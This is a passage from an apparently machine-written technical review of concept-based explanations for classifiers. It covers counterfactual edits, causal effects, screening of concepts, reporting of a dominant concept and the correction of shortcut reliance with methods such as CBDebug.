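A generator can also fail to make the requested edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two generators on combinations that hardly occur in the training photographs. One pasted facial hair onto women and left visible flaws. The other kept the original features instead of adding the hair. An analyst using the second generator might wrongly conclude that facial hair has no effect on the classifier, because the edited picture never contained any. The second generator also removed makeup when asked to change a face to male, because makeup and gender are correlated in the data.

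Some methods work in the opposite direction, starting from a chosen prediction and searching for a small change to the picture that produces it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a barely visible pattern resembling noise can change a network's decision without revealing any concept the network relies on. Ideally, each edited picture differs from the original in a single concept. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a method that produces several edited versions of a picture and aims to change a different attribute in each. Such searches can suggest concepts the analyst hadn't thought of, but the analyst still has to work out what changed.

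Even a small side effect can create a false result. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the edit that removes A also removes B from a fifth of the inputs that contain both. Since 90 percent of the inputs with A also have B, the measured effect of A is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, although A's true effect is zero.

The most direct way to check that an edit changed only the target concept is to score every listed concept before and after the edit, using detectors that don't share the tested model's weights. The analyst should also look at the pictures, because the detectors cover only the concepts on the list.

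Goyal and colleagues suggest two further checks, which they tried on coloured digits. An edit that changes the digit itself should have a large effect. The effect was 0.152, on a scale where 0.2 means that all the probability moves from one of the ten classes to another. An edit that changes a meaningless mark, which appears on a random half of the pictures, should have an effect close to zero, and the effect was 0.003. They point out that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. In particular, a random mark isn't correlated with anything, so the second check can't reveal a generator that adds beards when it adds wrinkles.

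### Total and direct effects

When one concept causes another, an edit to the first may validly change the second, depending on which effect the analyst wants to measure. The total effect includes the effects of any resulting changes in other concepts, while the direct effect is measured with all other concepts held fixed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes the same distinction between edits that change only the target attribute and edits that pass the change on to related attributes.

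Suppose ageing a face lowers a classifier's probability for "young" by 0.1 because of wrinkles, and grey hair lowers it by another 0.3. The direct effect of ageing is −0.1. If ageing also turns the hair grey in half of the pictures, the total effect is −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.25.

Grey hair is a mediator in this example, because it depends on the edited concept and influences the output. The analyst has to let mediators change when measuring a total effect and hold them fixed when measuring a direct effect. A confounder, which influences both the edited concept and other parts of the input, should stay fixed in both cases. A concept that merely tends to occur alongside the edited one, like the cars and bicycles, should also stay fixed in both.

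A concept is a driver if changing it with all else held fixed changes the output, so the direct effect identifies drivers. The total effect can be large even if the model never responds to the edited concept. For example, if gender influences people's education and a model's only input is the education section of a CV, gender has a total effect on the model's decisions but no direct effect. The total effect may still matter to someone checking whether the model treats men and women alike.

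Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculate both kinds of effect for classifiers of celebrity photographs. Their method combines the classifier with a causal model of how the concepts influence each other and a generator, StarGAN, that turns a new set of concept values into a picture. It measures the probability of sufficiency:

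probability of sufficiency = P(the prediction would switch if the concept changed | the current concept value and prediction)

One classifier labeled people as attractive or unattractive. Among young women without makeup whom it had labeled unattractive, adding makeup would change the label with a probability of 0.410 if the makeup could also affect the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if they stayed the same. The difference of 0.057 comes from the changes to the nose and eyebrows.

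That difference depends on the assumed causal model. Bjøru and colleagues obtained a range of 0.401 to 0.442 by considering every version of their model that fits the data, but all of these versions have the same arrows between concepts. They used a language model to help choose the direction of the arrows, and they acknowledge that some arrows, such as the one from gender to smiling, may reflect how the photographs were selected.

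For a classifier that judged whether people were young, grey hair clearly affected the prediction. Adding it would change the prediction to "old" with a probability of 0.318, compared with 0.002 for glasses. The probability was much higher for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). Bjøru and colleagues note that the pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, which may have contributed to the effect.

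Sufficiency scores can differ sharply from TCAV scores. For women whom the classifier judged unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, but adding them had a probability of sufficiency of only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV score. Another possible reason is that TCAV doesn't account for the size of an effect.

The results for men are harder to reconcile. TCAV suggested that arched eyebrows raised the "attractive" score for 97.7 percent of them. Yet adding arched eyebrows would change the prediction to "attractive" with a probability of only 0.003, while removing them would do so with a probability of 0.214.

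Some results may come from flawed edits, however. Adding stubble to pictures of women classified as unattractive changed the prediction to "attractive" in 13.9 percent of cases, which could easily be a side effect of the generator. An analyst who gets such an odd result should inspect the edited pictures before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

### Rewriting texts with a language model

For text, a language model can make the edit, for example by rewriting a job application as if the applicant had less experience. The rewrite may also change the tone, the length or other facts. Measuring how much these other changes matter requires texts for which someone knows the right answer.

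*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides such texts. A program draws a value for each concept, using rules for how the concepts affect each other. GPT-4o, a language model, then writes a text from these values, a made-up personality and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it and keeps everything else, including the random numbers from the first draw. GPT-4o then writes the text again, with the randomness in its word choice switched off. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care, because the rules make department depend on gender.

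The difference between a model's outputs for the two texts is the total effect of the change for that person. Toker and colleagues used these effects to score explanations of five language models. The texts were interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and applicants' personal statements, with about 900 to 1,300 pairs of each.

The table shows how several methods did on average. The error measures the distance from the true effects, so 0 is perfect. The order score measures how often a method correctly judges which of two changes has the greater effect on an output, so 1 is perfect:

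| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using similarity learned from the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations with LEACE (forum posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods use existing texts instead of edited ones. For each text, they find the three most similar texts with the desired value of the concept, then compare the model's outputs. All of them did better than rewriting, whose order score was about the same as guessing.

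The comparison puts rewriting at a disadvantage. The rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to infer how a change in one concept would affect the others, while the matching methods used texts that followed the program's rules. Language-model rewrites did better than matching on an earlier benchmark, which used restaurant reviews that people had edited. Toker and colleagues argue that this benchmark gave rewrites better scores for resembling human edits. Their results show that rewriting estimates total effects poorly when the rewriter lacks information about how the concepts depend on each other. It may do better at estimating direct effects, which don't require that information.

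The instructions given to the rewriter made only a small difference. In a test on the personal statements, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54 and an order score of 0.58. For the main comparison, Toker and colleagues chose an instruction that let mediators change, which gave 0.57 and 0.54 in the same test. They call it the best of the four they tried, but keeping all other concepts fixed did slightly better on both averages.

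The best matching method's advantage also depends on the model it explains. The method learned similarity from DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 when it explained another DeBERTa model but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o, only slightly lower than the 0.52 for matching on predicted concept values.

An analyst studying dominance mainly needs to know whether a method finds the most important concept. Toker and colleagues list the top three concepts for one model on each of three kinds of text. The best matching method put the right concept first for two of the three kinds, and rewriting did so for one. For the personal statements, both methods put education first, although work experience had the larger effect.

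Two precautions make rewrites more trustworthy. The first is to get several rewrites of each text, including some that change the wording but none of the concepts. If the wording-only rewrites also change the output, part of the measured effect comes from rewriting itself. The second is to have people check that each rewrite expresses the intended concept. Even in LIBERTy, human readers found only 84.7 percent of the intended concept values in the personal statements, compared with 97.9 percent in the interviews and all of them in the forum posts.

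### Screening concepts before editing

Making good edits for thousands of possible concepts would take too long, so it helps to narrow the list first. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a score to do this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. The score works on large multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text.

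Visual Concept Ranking starts with a list of up to 20,000 words. A CLIP model rates how well each word fits each picture. For each word, a regression on the tested model's activations then finds a concept vector that predicts those ratings. The word's score is the average rate at which an answer such as "malignant" becomes more likely as the activations move along the vector. Scoring a whole list took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card.

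Janizek and colleagues compared these scores with true effects in drawings of simple shapes. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B, an openly available multimodal model, on eight pairs of features, such as red and green objects or squares and circles. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the label, then measured each feature's effect on test pictures that contained every combination of the two features equally often, so that the other feature didn't distort the result.

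The correlation between score and effect was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed on the other two, which were about position (left or right, and top or bottom). Janizek and colleagues recommend heatmaps for position instead.

In a harder test, they left out the position pairs and used pictures for the explanation that differed from the training pictures. During training, one feature always predicted the label, and a second, spurious feature was more common in negative examples, appearing in 90 percent of them and in 10 percent of the positive ones. In the pictures used for the explanation, the spurious feature was instead more common in positive examples, appearing in 80 percent of them and in 20 percent of the negative ones.

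Across 60 models, Visual Concept Ranking found the expected negative direction for the spurious feature 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a baseline that only correlated CLIP's ratings with the model's outputs.

These percentages show how often the score was negative, not how often it matched the effect measured in each model. Since the other feature predicted the label perfectly, some models may have ignored the spurious one, and a negative score would be wrong for those models. The baseline also did slightly better when the two sets of pictures were similar, so the advantage of Visual Concept Ranking applies mainly when the analyst's pictures come from a different source than the training data. This is common when a hospital tests someone else's model.

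Janizek and colleagues then used the method on pictures of skin lesions. The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin). The pictures that scored highest for these words showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists use such ink to mark lesions for biopsy, so it is a likely shortcut.

The scores led to a prediction about OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a smaller version of the model. Ink should raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin with or without example pictures in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. To test this, the researchers generated pictures of bare skin and added four purple dots to each. The results matched the prediction in all four combinations of skin type and prompt.

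This is good evidence that the marks affected the model, because the screening predicted both where they would have a large effect and where they would have little. A control with dots in another colour would show whether the model responds to purple ink or to any dots. The result also shows that a concept's effect can depend on the prompt, so the analyst should test with the prompt people will use in practice.

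In further tests with OpenFlamingo-4B, placing skin patches on pictures of faces or scalps lowered the probability of "malignant". Janizek and colleagues describe this as a comparison of identical lesions on different backgrounds, but the generated skin had no lesions. The tests show that the background affects the output. To show that the model assigns too low a probability of malignancy to a cancer on the scalp, researchers would need pictures of the same lesion on the scalp and elsewhere.

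### Choosing between a score, a comparison and an edit

A screening score is enough to decide what to test next, but not to claim that a concept is dominant, because the concept's name may be wrong and the score doesn't measure how much the output would change if the concept were absent. In the skin pictures, the vector called "hair" responded mainly to scalps.

A matched comparison is enough when the concept often appears without the concepts that usually accompany it and the analyst has labels for those other concepts. In the example with A and B, the two concepts agreed in 90 percent of the 1,000 inputs, and 50 inputs had only A. If they had agreed in 99 percent, five inputs would have had only A. When the model predicts the class for about half of the inputs in a group, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points with 50 inputs and 22 points with five.

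The analyst also has to decide which concepts to match. Matching on a mediator holds it fixed, which removes the part of the total effect that passes through it.

An edit is necessary when two concepts almost never occur separately, as with yellow and peel texture in lemons. The analyst should then edit each concept alone and both together. Suppose the average lemon scores, with invented numbers, are:

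| Colour | Dimpled peel | Smooth peel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 10 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 3 |

Smoothing the peel causes a 1-point drop in either colour, and changing yellow to green causes a 6-point drop with either texture. The network relies mainly on yellow, so if a chart gives peel texture 60 percent of the importance, its tallest bar is mislabelled. Green is a better choice here than blue because unripe lemons are green and the network has probably seen some.

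The fourth picture, smooth and green, shows whether the two concepts can replace each other, which changing one at a time would miss.

Comparing the edits with the earlier changes to the network's activations is also useful. If removing the "peel texture" vector lowers the lemon score but smoothing the peel doesn't, the vector probably represents something else. If only smoothing the peel lowers the score, the vector may miss part of what the network detects, or the edit may have changed more than the peel.

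## Reporting a dominant concept and correcting a model that relies on it

After measuring how much of the importance for "lemon" belongs to peel texture and testing what happens without it, the analyst needs to report the result in a way other people can use. If peel texture or another concept turns out to be a shortcut, someone also has to correct the model.

### What to report

A statement such as "peel texture has 60 percent of the importance" leaves out choices that could have changed the figure. The table shows a fuller report with invented numbers:

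| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 pictures that the network classified as lemons, similar to those it will see in use |
| Importance score | Gradient times input at the last layer, combined by mean absolute value |
| Top share | Peel texture, 60% (95% interval: 57% to 63%, with the extraction repeated for each sample) |
| Other shares | Wedge shape 16%, pile of round yellow objects 12%, green objects on a tree 9%, watermark 3% |
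| Equivalent number of concepts | 2.4 |
| Unexplained part | 12% of the total when the leftover counts as a sixth bar |
| Leading concepts by subgroup | Peel texture in 820 pictures, wedge shape in 90, pile in 50, watermark in 40 |
| Intervention | Smoothing the peel lowers the average lemon score from 15 to 8. Turning the lemons green lowers it by 1.5, and an equally large edit to the background by 0.3 |
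| Diagnosis | Peel texture is a sound driver. The watermark may be a shortcut in 40 pictures |

The size of the unexplained part affects whether the analyst can call a concept dominant. Peel texture has 53 percent of the total with the unexplained part included, so it is still dominant. If the unexplained part were 20 percent, peel texture would have 48 percent, and the analyst could call it dominant only among the listed concepts.

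The subgroups reveal the watermark. A concept with 75 percent of the importance in 40 pictures and none in the other 960 has only 3 percent of the class total, so a reader who saw only the class shares would probably ignore it.

The intervention in this report is an edit to the pictures, because an ablation at the last layer would only reproduce the contributions already in the chart.

The analyst should also report how reliably a detector can find the dominant concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found that many concepts are harder for a classifier to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms.

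### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. The explanation then turned these marks into scores for four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the person's prediction of the model's output. Another group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

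| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but they barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. Concepts also had little advantage over example pictures. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between people (a standard deviation of 22 to 30 percentage points).

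The participants then chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing what percentage of the model's predictions each one explained correctly. 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent preferred 64, which leaves about 12 percent for 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers who are debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

### Whether explanations help readers predict the model

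Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation. In the ConSim study, Poché and colleagues measured it with language models as the readers. Each language model received a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. It usually also saw some texts with the classifier's outputs, and then predicted the outputs for new texts.

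When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference for GPT-4o-mini, apparently because it could guess that a text about operations belonged to "surgeon" without them. Explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". An analyst who wants to know whether readers understand a lemon chart should therefore test them on pictures that the network gets wrong, because readers can't predict the network's answer there by common sense.

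Explanations using concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, while those using concepts from principal component analysis ranked lower than giving no explanation. Three language models gave similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would.

Tests with people give some support to both findings. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people predicted a text classifier's outputs better with concept explanations than without them. On beer reviews, their accuracy was 98.3 percent with the paper's method and 83.3 percent with ConceptSHAP. However, people apparently saw the explanations while predicting, and an explanation can reveal the classifier's output. Poché and colleagues withheld explanations during the final test for this reason.

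In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions. A chart whose dominant concept is an artefact of the method could easily have the same effect, so the analyst should complete the checks before showing it to anyone.

### Leaving out the smaller concepts

A single concept is quick to read and easy to remember, but readers may mistake it for the whole explanation. They may then expect the network to fail on every lemon without visible peel, or overlook the watermark.

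Research on leaving out detail provides only indirect evidence. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught 99 people rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Some saw explanations that left out irrelevant details, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Others saw explanations that grouped equivalent details, such as "water or mud" for two habitats that lead to the same conclusion.

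Grouping details made people more accurate on new examples, but leaving details out alone did not. The group that tested omission alone had only 15 people, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Doing both made people faster than the full explanation did. None of the changes significantly affected people's confidence.

The study omitted only details that could not affect the answer, but concepts with smaller bars in a concept chart can affect it. The result therefore supports merging near-duplicates such as "peel texture" and "dimpled skin" more than deleting the other concepts.

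The risk to an explanation's accuracy is well measured. When Srivastava and colleagues tested earlier bottleneck models with five concepts per class, many predictions changed. But the risk that readers mistake a one-concept chart for the whole explanation is still an assumption. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested no list shorter than eight concepts, and the simulated readers in ConSim never saw the concepts below the cutoff, so neither study shows what readers infer when concepts are left out.

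The closest evidence comes from *When more precision is worse* (2026), whose participants did not seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the AI had used a scene's background. Readers who miss the significance of a visible concept may well fail to ask about concepts they can't see.

A direct test would give one group a chart with a single bar and another group the full chart. Both groups would predict the network's outputs for pictures without the dominant concept. Until someone runs such a test, a sensible compromise is to name the dominant concept in one sentence, followed by a chart with bars for up to about eight concepts, one bar for the remaining concepts and one for the leftover. Writers should also state whether the dominant concept is a good reason for the decision, because readers may not judge this themselves.

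### What to do after each diagnosis

The right response depends on why the concept has the tallest bar:

| Diagnosis | Model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound driver | Keep it, but test it on pictures where the concept is hidden | Report the concept as dominant |
| Shortcut | Correct it, then recompute the importance | Report the shortcut and the pictures it affects |
| Correlate | Don't change it yet | Find the driver and diagnose that instead |
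| Artefact of the method | Don't change it | Withdraw the figure and fix the method |

A dominant concept can make a network fragile even when it is a valid sign of the class. For example, a network that recognises lemons almost entirely by their peel may fail on peeled lemons. Adding pictures of peeled lemons to the training data would help.

Mistaking a correlate for a shortcut wastes effort. If the network responds to yellow, training it to ignore peel texture will barely change its decisions.

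Canizales and colleagues had a language model judge whether each concept in their explanations was relevant to the network's decision. Many of the explanations combined relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, such as water in pictures of ships. In such cases, the analyst should correct only the network's reliance on the irrelevant concepts.

### Removing a shortcut from a bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, a user can delete a concept by setting its weights to zero. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that this is often not enough, because the remaining concepts may carry the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may have little else to base its predictions on.

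Six people marked the unsound concepts in two kinds of bottleneck model. PIP-Net represents its 100 to 200 concepts as small picture patches, while Post-hoc CBM has 10 to 30 concepts, described in words. The table shows accuracy on the group of pictures that the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. MetaShift is another collection of photographs with misleading correlations.

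| Correction | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM, probably because Post-hoc CBM was smaller and had few other useful concepts. Ordinary retraining used the same biased pictures, so the model could learn the same shortcut through a different concept. "Forest" and "tree" were among the five most important concepts for landbirds before the correction, and "bamboo" was among the top five after ordinary retraining.

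CBDebug, the method of Enouen and Galhotra, changes the training data in three steps. It first uses the original model to score every training picture for the removed concepts. It then gives more weight to pictures in which those concepts point to the wrong class. To find the weights, it shuffles the class labels and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled combinations of labels and concept scores from the real ones:

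weight = η / (1 − η)

Here η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a combination comes from the shuffled data. Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95 percent of waterbirds on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5 percent of the real data but 25 percent of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5 percent of the real data and 25 percent of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the label.

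In the last step, CBDebug adds images of the removed concepts to some of the pictures with low weights, without changing their labels. For example, it blends bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. After Post-hoc CBM was retrained on this data, its five most important concepts for each class were all features of birds.

Post-hoc CBM's 51.9 percent has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and the weighting step alone did slightly better, at 55.6 percent. The method also removes a concept for every class at once, so it doesn't suit a concept that is a shortcut for one class but a sound reason for another.

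### When correcting one shortcut exposes another

Models often use several shortcuts, partly because training favours whatever is easy to learn. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increases reliance on another. They called this the Whac-A-Mole effect.

To study it, they built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They measured how much accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. The usual measure, worst-group accuracy, mainly reflects performance when both are misleading and can fail to show a change in the other two cases.

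Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how the effect can arise. In this theory, the correction is an edit that randomises a shortcut in every training picture, for example by swapping the background. The model is linear, and the shortcuts are independent of each other within each class. For a group of pictures, the margin in favour of the correct class is:

margin = strength of the sound feature + strengths of the uncorrected shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of those that disagree

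Suppose a network classifies birds with a strength of 3 for the bird itself, 4 for the background and 2 for a watermark. A positive margin means that it classifies the group correctly:

| Misleading shortcuts | No correction | Watermark corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Watermark | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Background | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

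Correcting the watermark makes the network fail when only the background is misleading, because the watermark no longer helps to outweigh the background. The strength of the background is still 4, so the network can fail this way without learning more about the background.

The lowest margin in each column nevertheless rises with each correction, from −3 to −1 or 1, and then to 3. Correcting the background alone makes every margin positive, because the bird then outweighs the watermark.

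Alavi tested the theory by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark. Correcting only for the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 percent, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 85.8 percent. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.4 percent after correcting only for the background and 98.2 percent after correcting for both. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues had written that the effects of interactions between shortcuts were unknown. Alavi's rule is a plausible explanation for at least the simple cases.

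The effect can be much larger when there are many shortcuts. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to small pictures of cats and dogs, then corrected the model's reliance on four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points on pictures in which only some of the other four shortcuts were misleading.

These tests used exact edits, which are rarely available in practice. With edits from a generative model, worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds reached only 78.9 percent. In the experiments with generated edits, only 14 to 43 percent of the edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background.

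An edit that accidentally changes the bird is worse than one that does nothing, because it teaches the network the wrong label. With only the background corrected, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4 to 63.4 percent when 5 percent of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class, which is slightly worse than no correction. Someone should inspect a sample of the edits before training on them.

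### Recomputing the importance after each correction

A correction changes the importance shares of concepts it never touched. In the example above, the shares are:

| Concept | No correction | Watermark corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 33% | 43% | 60% | 100% |
| Background | 44% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Watermark | 22% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

After the watermark correction, the background becomes a dominant concept, although its contribution to the class score has not changed. An analyst using the old chart would not know that the background now matters more to the decision. Comparing contributions as well as shares shows whether the network has learned to use the background more or has only stopped using the watermark.

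Retraining can also change what the network represents, so the analyst should extract the concepts again as well as recalculate the importance of the old ones. Both charts should use the same pictures and the same method of scoring importance, or differences between them may be unrelated to the correction.

The fully corrected model is the best of the four models, yet it relies more heavily on a single concept than the original did, so a lower top share is not a sign of success. Nor is a share of zero for a deleted concept, because deletion guarantees it and another concept may now carry the same information.

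The correction has succeeded for a shortcut if changing that shortcut in new pictures affects the class score no more than a harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing one water scene with another. The kind of edit used for comparison matters because Alavi's test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits when it compared them with simple pixel changes, but none when it compared them with edits of the same kind.

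The analyst should measure the class score as well as count changed predictions. When there were eight shortcuts, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the others outweighed it. Backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation in a similar way. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

The analyst also has to check accuracy in every group, including groups where only one shortcut is misleading. If the worst group improves but another gets worse, the correction is incomplete, and the new chart should help identify the next shortcut.

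Overall accuracy may fall even when a correction works. When a language model chose the concepts to remove from a bottleneck model for celebrity photographs, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. If the ordinary test pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, some of the original accuracy came from the shortcut and should disappear when the model is corrected.
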